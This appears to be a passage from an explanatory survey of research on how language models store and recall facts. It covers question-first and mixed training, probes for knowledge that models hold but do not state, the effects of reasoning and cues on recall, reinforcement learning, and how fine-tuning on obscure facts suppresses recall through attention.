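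Allen-Zhu and Li compare a model trained early on questions to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers before the textbook. In their account, the model learns from the questions to link attributes to names, then learns from the same people's biographies to connect those links with ordinary text. When it later learns the remaining biographies, it stores them in a form it can use to answer questions.

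Questions made up 80% of the training text in this experiment, and accuracy increased with their share. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the original Llama's training text came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They still recommend adding more questions to pretraining and rewriting rare but important documents. A small model can do the rewriting because it only has to rephrase the document.

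### Mixed training in models that already know language

These models are tiny by current standards. They were trained only on short biographies, mostly made from templates, with each person's facts repeated hundreds of times. Few real documents are repeated that often, and the result may not apply to a fact that appears only once. Allen-Zhu and Li do report similar findings in some larger tests, with a billion weights and 20 million people. A 2025 instalment of their series cuts the exposures to 100 per person and uses new sentences for each exposure, on the grounds that varied writing makes models store the facts themselves rather than patterns in the templates.

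Even so, a model trained only on biographies has seen no questions. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with two models that had already had ordinary pretraining, Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B. They used 10,000 invented people with one biography each, always in the same order. In two-stage training, the model learned all the biographies first and then the questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it learned both together.

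On the held-out people, Llama scored 35.9% after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training, while Pythia scored about 11% and 49%. Llama's 35.9% is far above the 9.7% of the model trained from scratch, so general pretraining seems to make later extraction easier. Mixed training still improved both models' scores a lot.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that mixed training makes the model use the same weights for biographies and for questions. To find such weights, they looked at how training had changed the model. After each training example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to every weight. For weight i, they added up these adjustments over the examples of one kind:

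Δ(i) = Σ lr(n) × g(i, n)

Here g(i, n) is the gradient for weight i on example n, and lr(n) is the learning rate at that step. They calculated one total for biographies and another for questions, then took the 100 million weights with the highest total on each list. The weights on both lists are the "shared parameters", which make up less than 2% of the model. (To save computing time, they estimated the totals from only 20 people.)

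They then reset only the shared parameters to their values from before the training. This lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.7% to 8.7% in the mixed-training model, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% in the two-stage model. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen parameters made almost no difference. Mixed training had produced only 1.2 times as many shared parameters as two-stage training, so their number can't explain much of the larger drop. The model must depend on them more after mixed training.

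Within the attention parts of the mixed model, the top 10% of components held more than 60% of the shared parameters, and undoing the changes to those components removed over 90% of the ability to recall facts. Zhang and colleagues examined one of these components using text about an invented person named Alexandra Leblanc. It attended to a piece of her surname both in her biography and in a question about her. In the model trained in two stages, the same component's attention was more scattered, and its patterns for the biography and the question did not match.

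Mixing plausibly works because the model learns one way to get from a name to an attribute and uses it for both kinds of text. But the evidence is much weaker for Pythia. Resetting its shared parameters after mixed training lowered its accuracy by only 8.9 percentage points, from about 49%, although mixing had helped it as much as it had helped Llama. The reset also shows only that Llama needs its shared parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not worked out how these parameters improve recall.

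### Questions before documents

Mixing in questions works well for invented people, but a developer adding new documents to an existing model usually has no questions about them yet. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked whether training the model first on questions about other documents could help.

The experiments used Llama-2, with 7 or 70 billion weights, and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on topics from 2023, which the model had probably not seen. The test covered 256 articles about films, and another 1,720 film articles, with questions, were available for training. Before any of this training, the smaller model answered 9.5% of the test questions, or 72.2% with the right article in the prompt. After repeated training on the test articles, it could predict their text almost perfectly but answered only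 27.6% of the questions without the article. The usual next step, fine-tuning on questions about the other films, raised this to 30.3%.

Jiang and colleagues then put the questions first. Their best version had three steps:

1. Train on questions about the training films.
2. Train on the same questions together with the articles that answer them.
3. Train on the test articles, with no more questions afterwards.

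This brought the smaller model to 48.1%. The larger model, which skipped the first step, scored 62.7%, compared with 46.4% for the usual order. Mixing all the training data together helped here too, but less, with scores of 39.4% for the smaller model and 57.1% for the larger one.

An example from their data suggests why order matters. The article about *Oppenheimer* says in the middle of a paragraph that Jennifer Lame handled the editing, but that sentence doesn't name the film, just as sentences in the biographies use "she" instead of a name. A model that has already learned the answer to "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" links the film to the editor before it reads the sentence, and can learn how such sentences relate to such questions.

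Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing only the order of questions and articles in the second step. Accuracy was 38.2% when all the repeats of a question came before all the repeats of its article, and 27.2% in the opposite order. When the repeats were spread over the whole of training, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 45.9% and 43.2%, presumably because after the first pass every article had a question somewhere before it. To check whether the usual order does badly because fine-tuning on questions makes the model forget the test articles, they included those articles again during fine-tuning, but the score stayed at 30.2%.

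Starting with questions is not enough on its own, though. Practice on questions without their articles raised the smaller model's score only from 27.6% to 28.6%, although it raised the larger model's from 41.7% to 49.7%. Repetition also mattered. The smaller model scored 33.3% after one pass through the training questions and articles, only three points higher than with the usual order, and 45.4% after three passes.

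The skill carries over to other subjects. A model that had practised on questions and articles about subjects other than film scored 36.9% on the film test, compared with 23.6% for a model trained in the usual order. The same kind of practice on Wikipedia also helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people. A model that had practised this way answered 58.1% of the questions about those people, compared with 29.6% for a model trained only on the biographies.

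Allen-Zhu and Li cite this work as confirmation that their results apply to pretrained models. Jiang and colleagues stress that in their own experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on questions after the documents did help, by about three points in the smaller model and five in the larger. They suggest that Llama-2's pretraining data already included questions and answers, which gave the model some practice in extracting facts. If so, the two results are consistent, because questions help most when they come before the facts, and a model with broad pretraining has already been trained on some.

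Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, challenge the idea that repetition in one wording makes facts hard to extract. They had eight language models memorise subject-answer pairs joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models could then retrieve the memorised facts through those prompts. This appears to conflict with the biography result, but the training text here had no birth dates or universities to use as cues, so the models had to link each answer to its subject. Repeating one wording may do little harm if the subject is the only cue to the answer.

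## Facts a model holds but does not state

In the biography experiments, the researchers wrote the training data, so they knew which facts a model had read. With an ordinary pretrained model, researchers have to work out from its behaviour whether a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact or holds it but fails to produce it. Estimating how much fine-tuning could extract requires telling these cases apart.

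### Ranking answers instead of generating them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question q, they collect right answers (there may be several, such as "NYC" and "New York City") and plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a a score S(q, a). They then look at every pair of one right and one wrong answer:

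K(q) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, which makes four pairs. K is 0.75 if the right answer outscores three of the wrong ones, and 1 if it outscores all four, which counts as full knowledge. The formal definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question to save computing time.

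The result depends on where the scores come from. "External" scores use only the probabilities that the model outputs. The simplest is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × …

Another external score is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An "internal" score can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, trained to estimate from the activations whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score does, they say the model has "hidden knowledge".

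They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The candidates were the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, plus the right answer if it had not come up. One of the questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

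| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

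The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. The relative gap over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Scoring a proposed answer by asking the model about it always worked better than using the probability of generating it, so even without a probe, these models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

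For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one in cases that made up 9% of all questions. Counting only cases where the right answer also had a generation probability below 1% lowered the figure to 7.2%. "Volvo Buses" was one right answer that never appeared in the samples, although the shorter "Volvo" did.

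### What the probe may have learned

A probe is itself trained, so it might learn the task rather than read out facts the model already holds. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training data. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. They chose relations with so many possible answers that always guessing a common one would rarely be correct. They also took the wrong candidate answers from the model's own samples, which are harder to rule out than random names.

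They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer. For each question, they paired the model's right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the training data had mixed right answers to familiar questions with wrong answers to unfamiliar ones, the probe could have learned to detect whether a question was familiar, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

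These precautions make it unlikely that the probe memorised the answers. It could still have learned what a plausible answer looks like, for instance that spouses often share a nationality. The word-counting classifier that Zhong and colleagues trained did fairly well using only patterns in names. Applying the same probe to a model that had never read the facts would be a useful comparison.

Full knowledge also depends only on the order of the scores. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, so it ranked them with little confidence. With one right answer and four wrong ones, a random ranking puts the right answer first one time in five. Luck matters much less when there are many candidates, and the counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question on average. The average gap is therefore decent evidence that the activations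 contain information missing from the outputs. A probe ranking the right answer first is much weaker evidence that the model knows a particular fact.

### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Probes need access to a model's activations, which the developers of most leading models don't provide. Calderon and colleagues used only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and asked 13 models about each one with and without the original context.

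In the test of whether a model has encoded a fact, the model sees the source text up to the point where the answer would appear, about 116 words on average. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question that replaces it. In the test of whether it knows the fact, the model answers the two direct questions (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed ones (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?) mentioned earlier, without seeing the text. The model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right.

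A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two tests with context, and as known if it passes all four questions without context. The knowledge test runs once with "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before answering, and once without. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
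| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded nearly all the facts (95–98%) but still could not recall 11–12%, even with thinking. Smaller models more often lack the fact itself. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. As encoding improved, recall failures, in which a model has encoded a fact but can't state it, became more common, peaking at 33% with thinking and 40% without.

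Kandpal and colleagues found that models often get rare facts wrong. In the strongest models, much of this difficulty seems to lie in recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. In a small model such as Gemma 3 4B, encoding differs much more between rare and popular facts.

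Recall also depends on the direction of the question. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reversed ones. When the models could choose from four options, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hold the facts in both directions. But multiple choice is a weaker test, since a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right one.

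The context in the encoding test may also let a model guess the answer. For example, a passage about a young band in Manchester narrows down the clubs it could have played in. To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that the preceding text did not give away, and they did not allow thinking in the encoding test. In models optimised for thinking, they also found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. This difference suggests that the encoding test detects stored facts. It is not conclusive, because a fact that is easy to guess from context may also be easy to work out by thinking. The researchers accept that inference could produce part of the difference.

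The gap between encoding and recall also depends partly on definitions, because a model must pass all four questions to count as knowing a fact, a much higher bar than for encoding it. If a model passed each question for 93% of facts, and its failures were independent, it would know only 0.93⁴, or about 75%, of the facts. The real effect is smaller because failures surely overlap on the same facts. Even on direct questions alone, GPT-5 fails to recall about 17% of the facts it encodes.

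### How reasoning helps with simple facts

Surprisingly, thinking helps even with a question like the one about Oasis, which has no intermediate steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off without changing the stored facts. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, for up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at higher k. On one set, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score in some cases. Reasoning therefore does more than make an already likely answer more reliable. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

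Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from additional computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the sentence once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole improvement. Beyond a certain length, more repetition stopped helping or made the results worse, and the repeated sentence never matched real reasoning.

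The rest of the improvement seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts in each reasoning text, removed statements that gave the answer to the question, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The list still included facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, which may sometimes have made the answer easier to guess. Recalling related facts is also risky, because reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

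### Supplying the first token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion weights, by starting each response with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue for a one-token answer would be the whole answer.

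Across three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. It corrected at least 40% in the two largest models and in all the others except the three weakest. In Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected 46% of the errors but also made 5.5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

Random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 percentage points on average. Sok and colleagues also started the answers of two Llama models with the most likely wrong token among the model's own candidates. This lowered accuracy by 7–15 points, while the right token raised it by 9–23 points on the same questions. To improve accuracy, the first token therefore has to begin the right answer, not just a plausible one.

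But the right token also gives something away. If a model learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", it can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong cues in a more careful way:

1. They selected questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates.
2. They paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as two locations, and gave each question its own first token and its partner's. Every token thus served once as the right cue and once as the wrong one.
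3. They compared cues that the model had considered about equally likely beforehand, and measured how confidently it continued after each.

Both cues usually made the model change its answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions after the right cue and on 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer does not show that the model recognised anything. But the four models in this test continued more confidently from the right cue than from the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

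This is fairly modest evidence of recognition, and it may reflect only partial knowledge. A model that associates a composer with Norway might assign higher probability to the rest of a Norwegian surname even if it has not learned who the composer's teacher was.

Sampling the model's reasoning without the cue provides a further check. Llama-3.1-8B found the right answer in at least one of 16 reasoning attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. With 16 attempts, some of these successes may also be luck. Recognising a right start is also easier than finding one. When Llama-3.1-8B chose among possible starts by its own confidence, it usually chose its original wrong start, so the method helped little.

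### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the rewards its own answers receive, can make rare right answers more common. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used it to train models to answer factual questions without any reasoning. The model sampled several answers to each question, and a larger model judged whether they were right. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without giving the model a written answer to copy.

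The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training data, even in different words. They compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, and with fine-tuning only on the model's own right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores on four sets of questions were:

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
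| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on own right answers | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

Models from two other families also improved on the first three sets, and the average relative gain from reinforcement learning was about 27%. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. No method helped much on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that the models rarely answered correctly to begin with.

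Yang and colleagues found that, given 256 attempts, the model could usually produce the answers that reinforcement learning later made reliable. Before training, they also sampled 128 answers to each test question that the model got wrong. When 9–16 of those samples were right, reinforcement learning corrected the model's main answer about 52% of the time, compared with only 6–13% when none were right. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly works by making the model more likely to state facts it already holds.

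Some of the model's successes in 256 attempts before training could be guesses, but the gains are hard to explain as new knowledge from the training data once facts shared with the test data are removed. A few points of the gains may come from better wording, because the judge marked more right answers wrong before training than after it. In a check of 200 answers, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of those from before training and 95% of those from after it, and every disagreement was over an answer that the annotators accepted and the judge rejected.

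The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Over repeated attempts during training, the model occasionally gave a right answer, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* offers a stricter test of whether such gains come from recall.

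In that 2025 paper, the training questions covered rare facts, and the test questions covered common facts about different relations. After training, the model began to produce common facts that it could not produce before. Exposure to the training facts is unlikely to explain this. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning that comes before an answer.

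How much fine-tuning can extract depends on the model. For the three models in *Inside-Out*, choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The same probe would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer. Even then, most answers would have been wrong, and the models had probably never stored some of those facts. In frontier models, nearly all the Wikipedia facts passed the encoding test, so fine-tuning has more to extract and less to teach, at least for facts as well documented as these.

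Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably bring out the facts a model holds, and it can suppress them by shifting attention away from the subject. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it did not improve Llama's results on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, but on PopQA it achieved about three quarters or more of the gain from reinforcement learning in all three models.

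## Why fine-tuning on well-known facts extracts more

Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on questions about famous people works better than fine-tuning it on questions about obscure people, even when the test questions are about less famous people. They argue that obscure examples teach a model to rely less on the subject of a question and more on its type. The model then gives an answer that would suit many questions of that type, even though the right answer is in its weights.

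### A simulation with only familiar facts

With a real model, the obscure facts might be missing from the pretraining data. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this by inventing a tiny language in which every subject, relation and answer is a single token. Each pretraining text lists the three in that order, such as "Lincoln birthplace Hodgenville". The subjects follow a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common subject appears with probability proportional to 1/k^α, so a few subjects appear often and most appear rarely. All relations are equally common.

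Each question replaces the relation token r with a new token p that the model never saw in pretraining. Each relation has its own p. The model has to learn from fine-tuning that "Lincoln p" has the same answer as "Lincoln birthplace". One copy of the model was fine-tuned on questions about the most popular subjects in the fine-tuning data, and another on questions about the least popular. Both then answered questions about other subjects.

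The copy trained on popular subjects scored about 10 percentage points higher than the copy trained on less popular ones. Every training example was true, used the same format as the test and stated a fact from pretraining. The gap appeared even when the pretrained model could complete every fact in its original form, so facts missing from the model can't explain it.

Two further results suggest that the gap depends on how firmly the model has stored the facts. The gap widened with a larger α, which makes rare subjects rarer, and nearly closed with a more even distribution. More pretraining also narrowed it, presumably because the model had then seen even the rare facts often enough to store them firmly. Developers of real models can't easily do the same, since they train for roughly one pass over their data.

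### How attention can hide a stored fact

To explain the gap, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and no feed-forward part. Each token t has a fixed vector φ(t). A matrix W_V, the value matrix, turns that vector into a list of scores, one for each possible answer. For a question made up of a subject s and a question token p, the model adds the two lists, weighted by attention:

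scores = Att_s · W_V φ(s) + Att_p · W_V φ(p)

The two attention weights add up to 1, and the answer with the highest total wins. The salience of a fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer:

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

Here φ(a)ᵀ picks out the entry for answer a from the subject's list. Salience doesn't depend on attention, so it measures what the weights store rather than what the model outputs. In this simplified model, salience grows at least in proportion to the number of times the fact appears in pretraining, provided the subject doesn't appear too often in other facts.

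The model still needs the question token, because "Lincoln" on its own supports "president" and "lawyer" as well as "Hodgenville". The question token has to add support for the right kind of answer. But if it gets too much weight, the model gives the answer that the question token supports most on its own.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A subject adds the fact's salience, S, to the score of the right answer and nothing to any other. The question token for occupations adds 2 to the score of "actor", a generic answer, and nothing to the right one. S is 6 for one fact and 1 for another.

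| Attention to the subject | Score for "actor" | Right answer, S = 6 | Right answer, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 4.2 (wins) | 0.7 (wins) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 3.0 (wins) | 0.5 (loses) |

At 0.7 the model answers both questions correctly. At 0.5 it calls the second person an actor, although W_V hasn't changed and the right occupation is still in it. In general, the model gets a fact wrong if

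Att_s × S ≤ Att_p × d

where d is how much more the question token supports its favourite answer than the right one. With d = 2, the fact with a salience of 1 fails once attention to the subject drops to two thirds. The fact with a salience of 6 survives until it drops to a quarter.

### How obscure examples shift attention

Fine-tuning changes attention according to which of the two tokens is more useful for the training answer. Ghosal and colleagues measure usefulness as follows, where f is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to the answers:

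s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

p_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(p)

Each quantity is the score a token gives to the right answer, minus the average score it gives to all answers, weighted by their current probabilities. A training step then changes W_KQ, the matrix that determines attention, in this direction:

−∂L/∂W_KQ ∝ (s_rel − p_rel) · (φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ − φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ)

L is the training loss. The term φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ changes this subject's attention score, and φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ changes the question token's. Training raises the score of whichever is more useful and lowers the other's.

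In the invented example, suppose the training question is about an actor, and the model currently gives "actor" a probability of P. Training on either a famous or an obscure actor teaches the model to say "actor", but only the famous one teaches it to use the name. A famous actor with a salience of 6 gives s_rel = 6(1 − P), while the question token gives p_rel = 2(1 − P). The difference, s_rel − p_rel, is positive, so attention moves towards the subject. For an obscure actor with a salience of 1, the difference is −(1 − P), so attention moves towards the question token.

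Training on a single example also affects questions about other people, because all questions about an occupation share the question token's score. If that score rises, every other subject gets less attention in those questions. A rise of only about 0.85 would reduce a subject's attention from 0.7 to 0.5 in the table, and many small updates could add up to that. Examples about famous people lower the shared score, which protects facts that aren't in the training data.

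According to the formula, an obscure example pushes attention away from the subject only if the question token supports the answer better than the subject does. If the obscure person is a beekeeper but the question token favours "actor", the update moves attention towards the name instead. Obscure facts with typical answers should therefore do the most harm.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on their artificial language. As fine-tuning continued, attention to the question token approached 1 and accuracy fell steeply.

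### Same questions and answers, different popularity

In a real dataset, popular and obscure subjects may come with different relations and answers. PopQA-Controlled, a test that Ghosal and colleagues built from the PopQA question set, removes both differences. It uses three relations (country, sport and occupation) and, for training, only the questions with the most common answer to each ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"). They split these questions into two halves by the subject's popularity. For example, the more popular half includes a question about the occupation of the actor Vanessa Angel (popularity 157,667, based on her Wikipedia page), and the less popular half includes the same question about the actor Edwin Wallock (68).

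The test questions cover the same relations but have other answers, so a model that always says "actor" would score zero.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the obscure half | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the popular half | 44.5% |

The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on well-known facts did better as less popular questions were added. The salience account predicts this, since a model can still recall well-stored facts after a loss of attention that hides weaker ones. The result also rules out the idea that a model simply does best on the kind of subject it trained on, because then training on the obscure half would have been better preparation for obscure questions.

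Ghosal and colleagues then measured attention in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. For each attention head, they took the highest attention score from the last token of the prompt to any token of the subject, then averaged these scores within each layer. Beyond the first few layers, the average was clearly lower in the model trained on the obscure half.

The design favours the shortcut because every training question about an occupation has the same answer, so the model can predict the answer from the question alone. This helps expose the mechanism, but the effect may differ in size on data with more varied answers.

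### Ordinary question sets

Ghosal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on PopQA, EntityQuestions (another set of questions about people, places and works) and the history questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used the base versions of the Llama model and Mistral-7B, which had not been fine-tuned before. Fine-tuning on the popular half beat fine-tuning on the obscure half by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions.

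MMLU questions have no single subject whose page views could measure popularity, so familiarity here means how well the pretrained model predicts each example.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar half | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Less familiar half | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| All of it | 58.8% | 67.4% |

These MMLU results from Ghosal and colleagues are weaker evidence for the salience account, because a question the model predicts well may just be easy. Still, both models did better when fine-tuned on the more familiar half than on the full set. On the other two question sets, fine-tuning on a popular subset also matched or beat fine-tuning on the full data. The additional questions brought no benefit, even though their answers were true and in the right format.

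Poor training settings don't seem to explain the gap. Ghosal and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings separately for each dataset, and used LoRA because it consistently outperformed full fine-tuning on their validation data.

Fine-tuning on a randomly chosen half of the data did only slightly worse than fine-tuning on the popular half, and far better than fine-tuning on the obscure half. So a developer probably doesn't have to remove every obscure fact. In the one-layer model, updates from popular examples counteract those from obscure ones, which may explain the result. The obscure half is something of a worst case, since few developers would train only on obscure facts.

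### How much of the gain is format?

Fine-tuning on even the obscure half of PopQA-Controlled raised accuracy from 20.1% to 37.4%, a gain of about 17 points, compared with 24 for the popular half. Suppressing facts should by itself have lowered accuracy, so training on obscure examples must also do something useful, probably teaching the model to give short, direct answers.

The scoring allows for some differences in format, because Ghosal and colleagues counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in its first 10 tokens. "She is a politician" would pass, but an answer that followed a long introduction would not. They did not report a score for the original model with worked examples in the prompt, which would have shown how much of the 17 points a better format could produce. Format should not explain the 7-point difference between the two halves, since both teach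 the same one.

Later experiments suggest that models learn the answer format quickly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. After one or two passes through the data, the model correctly answered 93% of separate questions about known facts. It could already answer those questions reliably when the prompt included worked examples, so this early training mostly taught it to use the right format without examples.

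Fine-tuning can also work with very small datasets. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that five models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families improved as the number of examples rose from 60 to 240, and did best at 240. More data often made them worse. With 1,920 examples, performance depended heavily on how well the model already knew the training facts. These results fit the idea that the first few hundred examples teach the format, after which the choice of facts starts to matter.

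### The gap in newer models

The original experiments used models from 2023. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and a later version of Mistral-7B. They divided the training facts into known and unknown, counting a fact as known if the model gave the right answer at least once in several attempts with worked examples in the prompt. This differs from dividing facts into popular and obscure, because the unknown group probably includes facts that the model never stored during pretraining.

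Llama-3.1 still scored higher after training on known facts than after training on unknown ones. With training stopped at the best point, the scores were 40.3% and 28.3% on EntityQuestions, and 36.8% and 31.3% on PopQA. Longer training widened both gaps. Gong and colleagues describe the gap as consistently smaller in the instruction-tuned versions of the models, but on PopQA their figures mostly show a slightly larger gap for the instruction-tuned Mistral and little difference for Llama.

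On relations left out of the training data, the EntityQuestions model fine-tuned on well-known facts led by 9 points, but on MMLU it led by only about one point. The one-layer model predicts something similar, because an update affects only questions that share the question token. Real questions about different relations share words such as "what" and usually end in a question mark, so a change in attention could plausibly carry over from one relation to another. It would have less effect on a long multiple-choice question like those in MMLU.

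Prompts with worked examples closed most of the gap. Some of these examples also included written-out reasoning. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1.

| Test | Training facts | Question only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Known | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| EntityQuestions | Unknown | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| PopQA | Known | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| PopQA | Unknown | 31.3% | 39.8% |

A few examples in the prompt brought back many correct answers, which is good evidence that training on unknown facts had suppressed the other facts, since the examples could not have restored so many answers if those facts had been erased. The result may overstate how fully the gap closes, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. On MMLU, the examples helped both Llama models a great deal but widened the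 gap.

Gong and colleagues explain the gap differently from Ghosal and colleagues. They picture a model's knowledge as a graph in which each fact is a link from a subject to an answer, and subjects with similar vectors are neighbours. Learning one fact can also link the neighbours of its subject to the neighbours of its answer. Known facts tend to lie in crowded parts of the graph, so training on them creates many such links, while training on an unknown fact may create only one. Worked examples temporarily add the missing links.

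This account fits the finding that the gap narrows with prompts, but it doesn't easily explain the PopQA-Controlled results. Every training question about occupations in that dataset had the answer "actor", so new links should lead to "actor" and similar answers. It isn't obvious why they would help a model answer "scientist" or "politician". The graph account also makes it hard to tell recall from a good guess, because a link copied from a neighbour can be right even if the model never stored the fact.

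### Is the shift in attention the cause?

The attention measurements in the Llama model show only that attention to the subject and accuracy fell together. A model that fails to recall a fact for some other reason might also attend less to the subject. A model with many layers can also fail in more ways, because its feed-forward parts must first add the right information to the subject's vector, as Geva and colleagues described. The salience of a fact is harder to measure in such a model than in the one-layer version, so popularity serves as a proxy.

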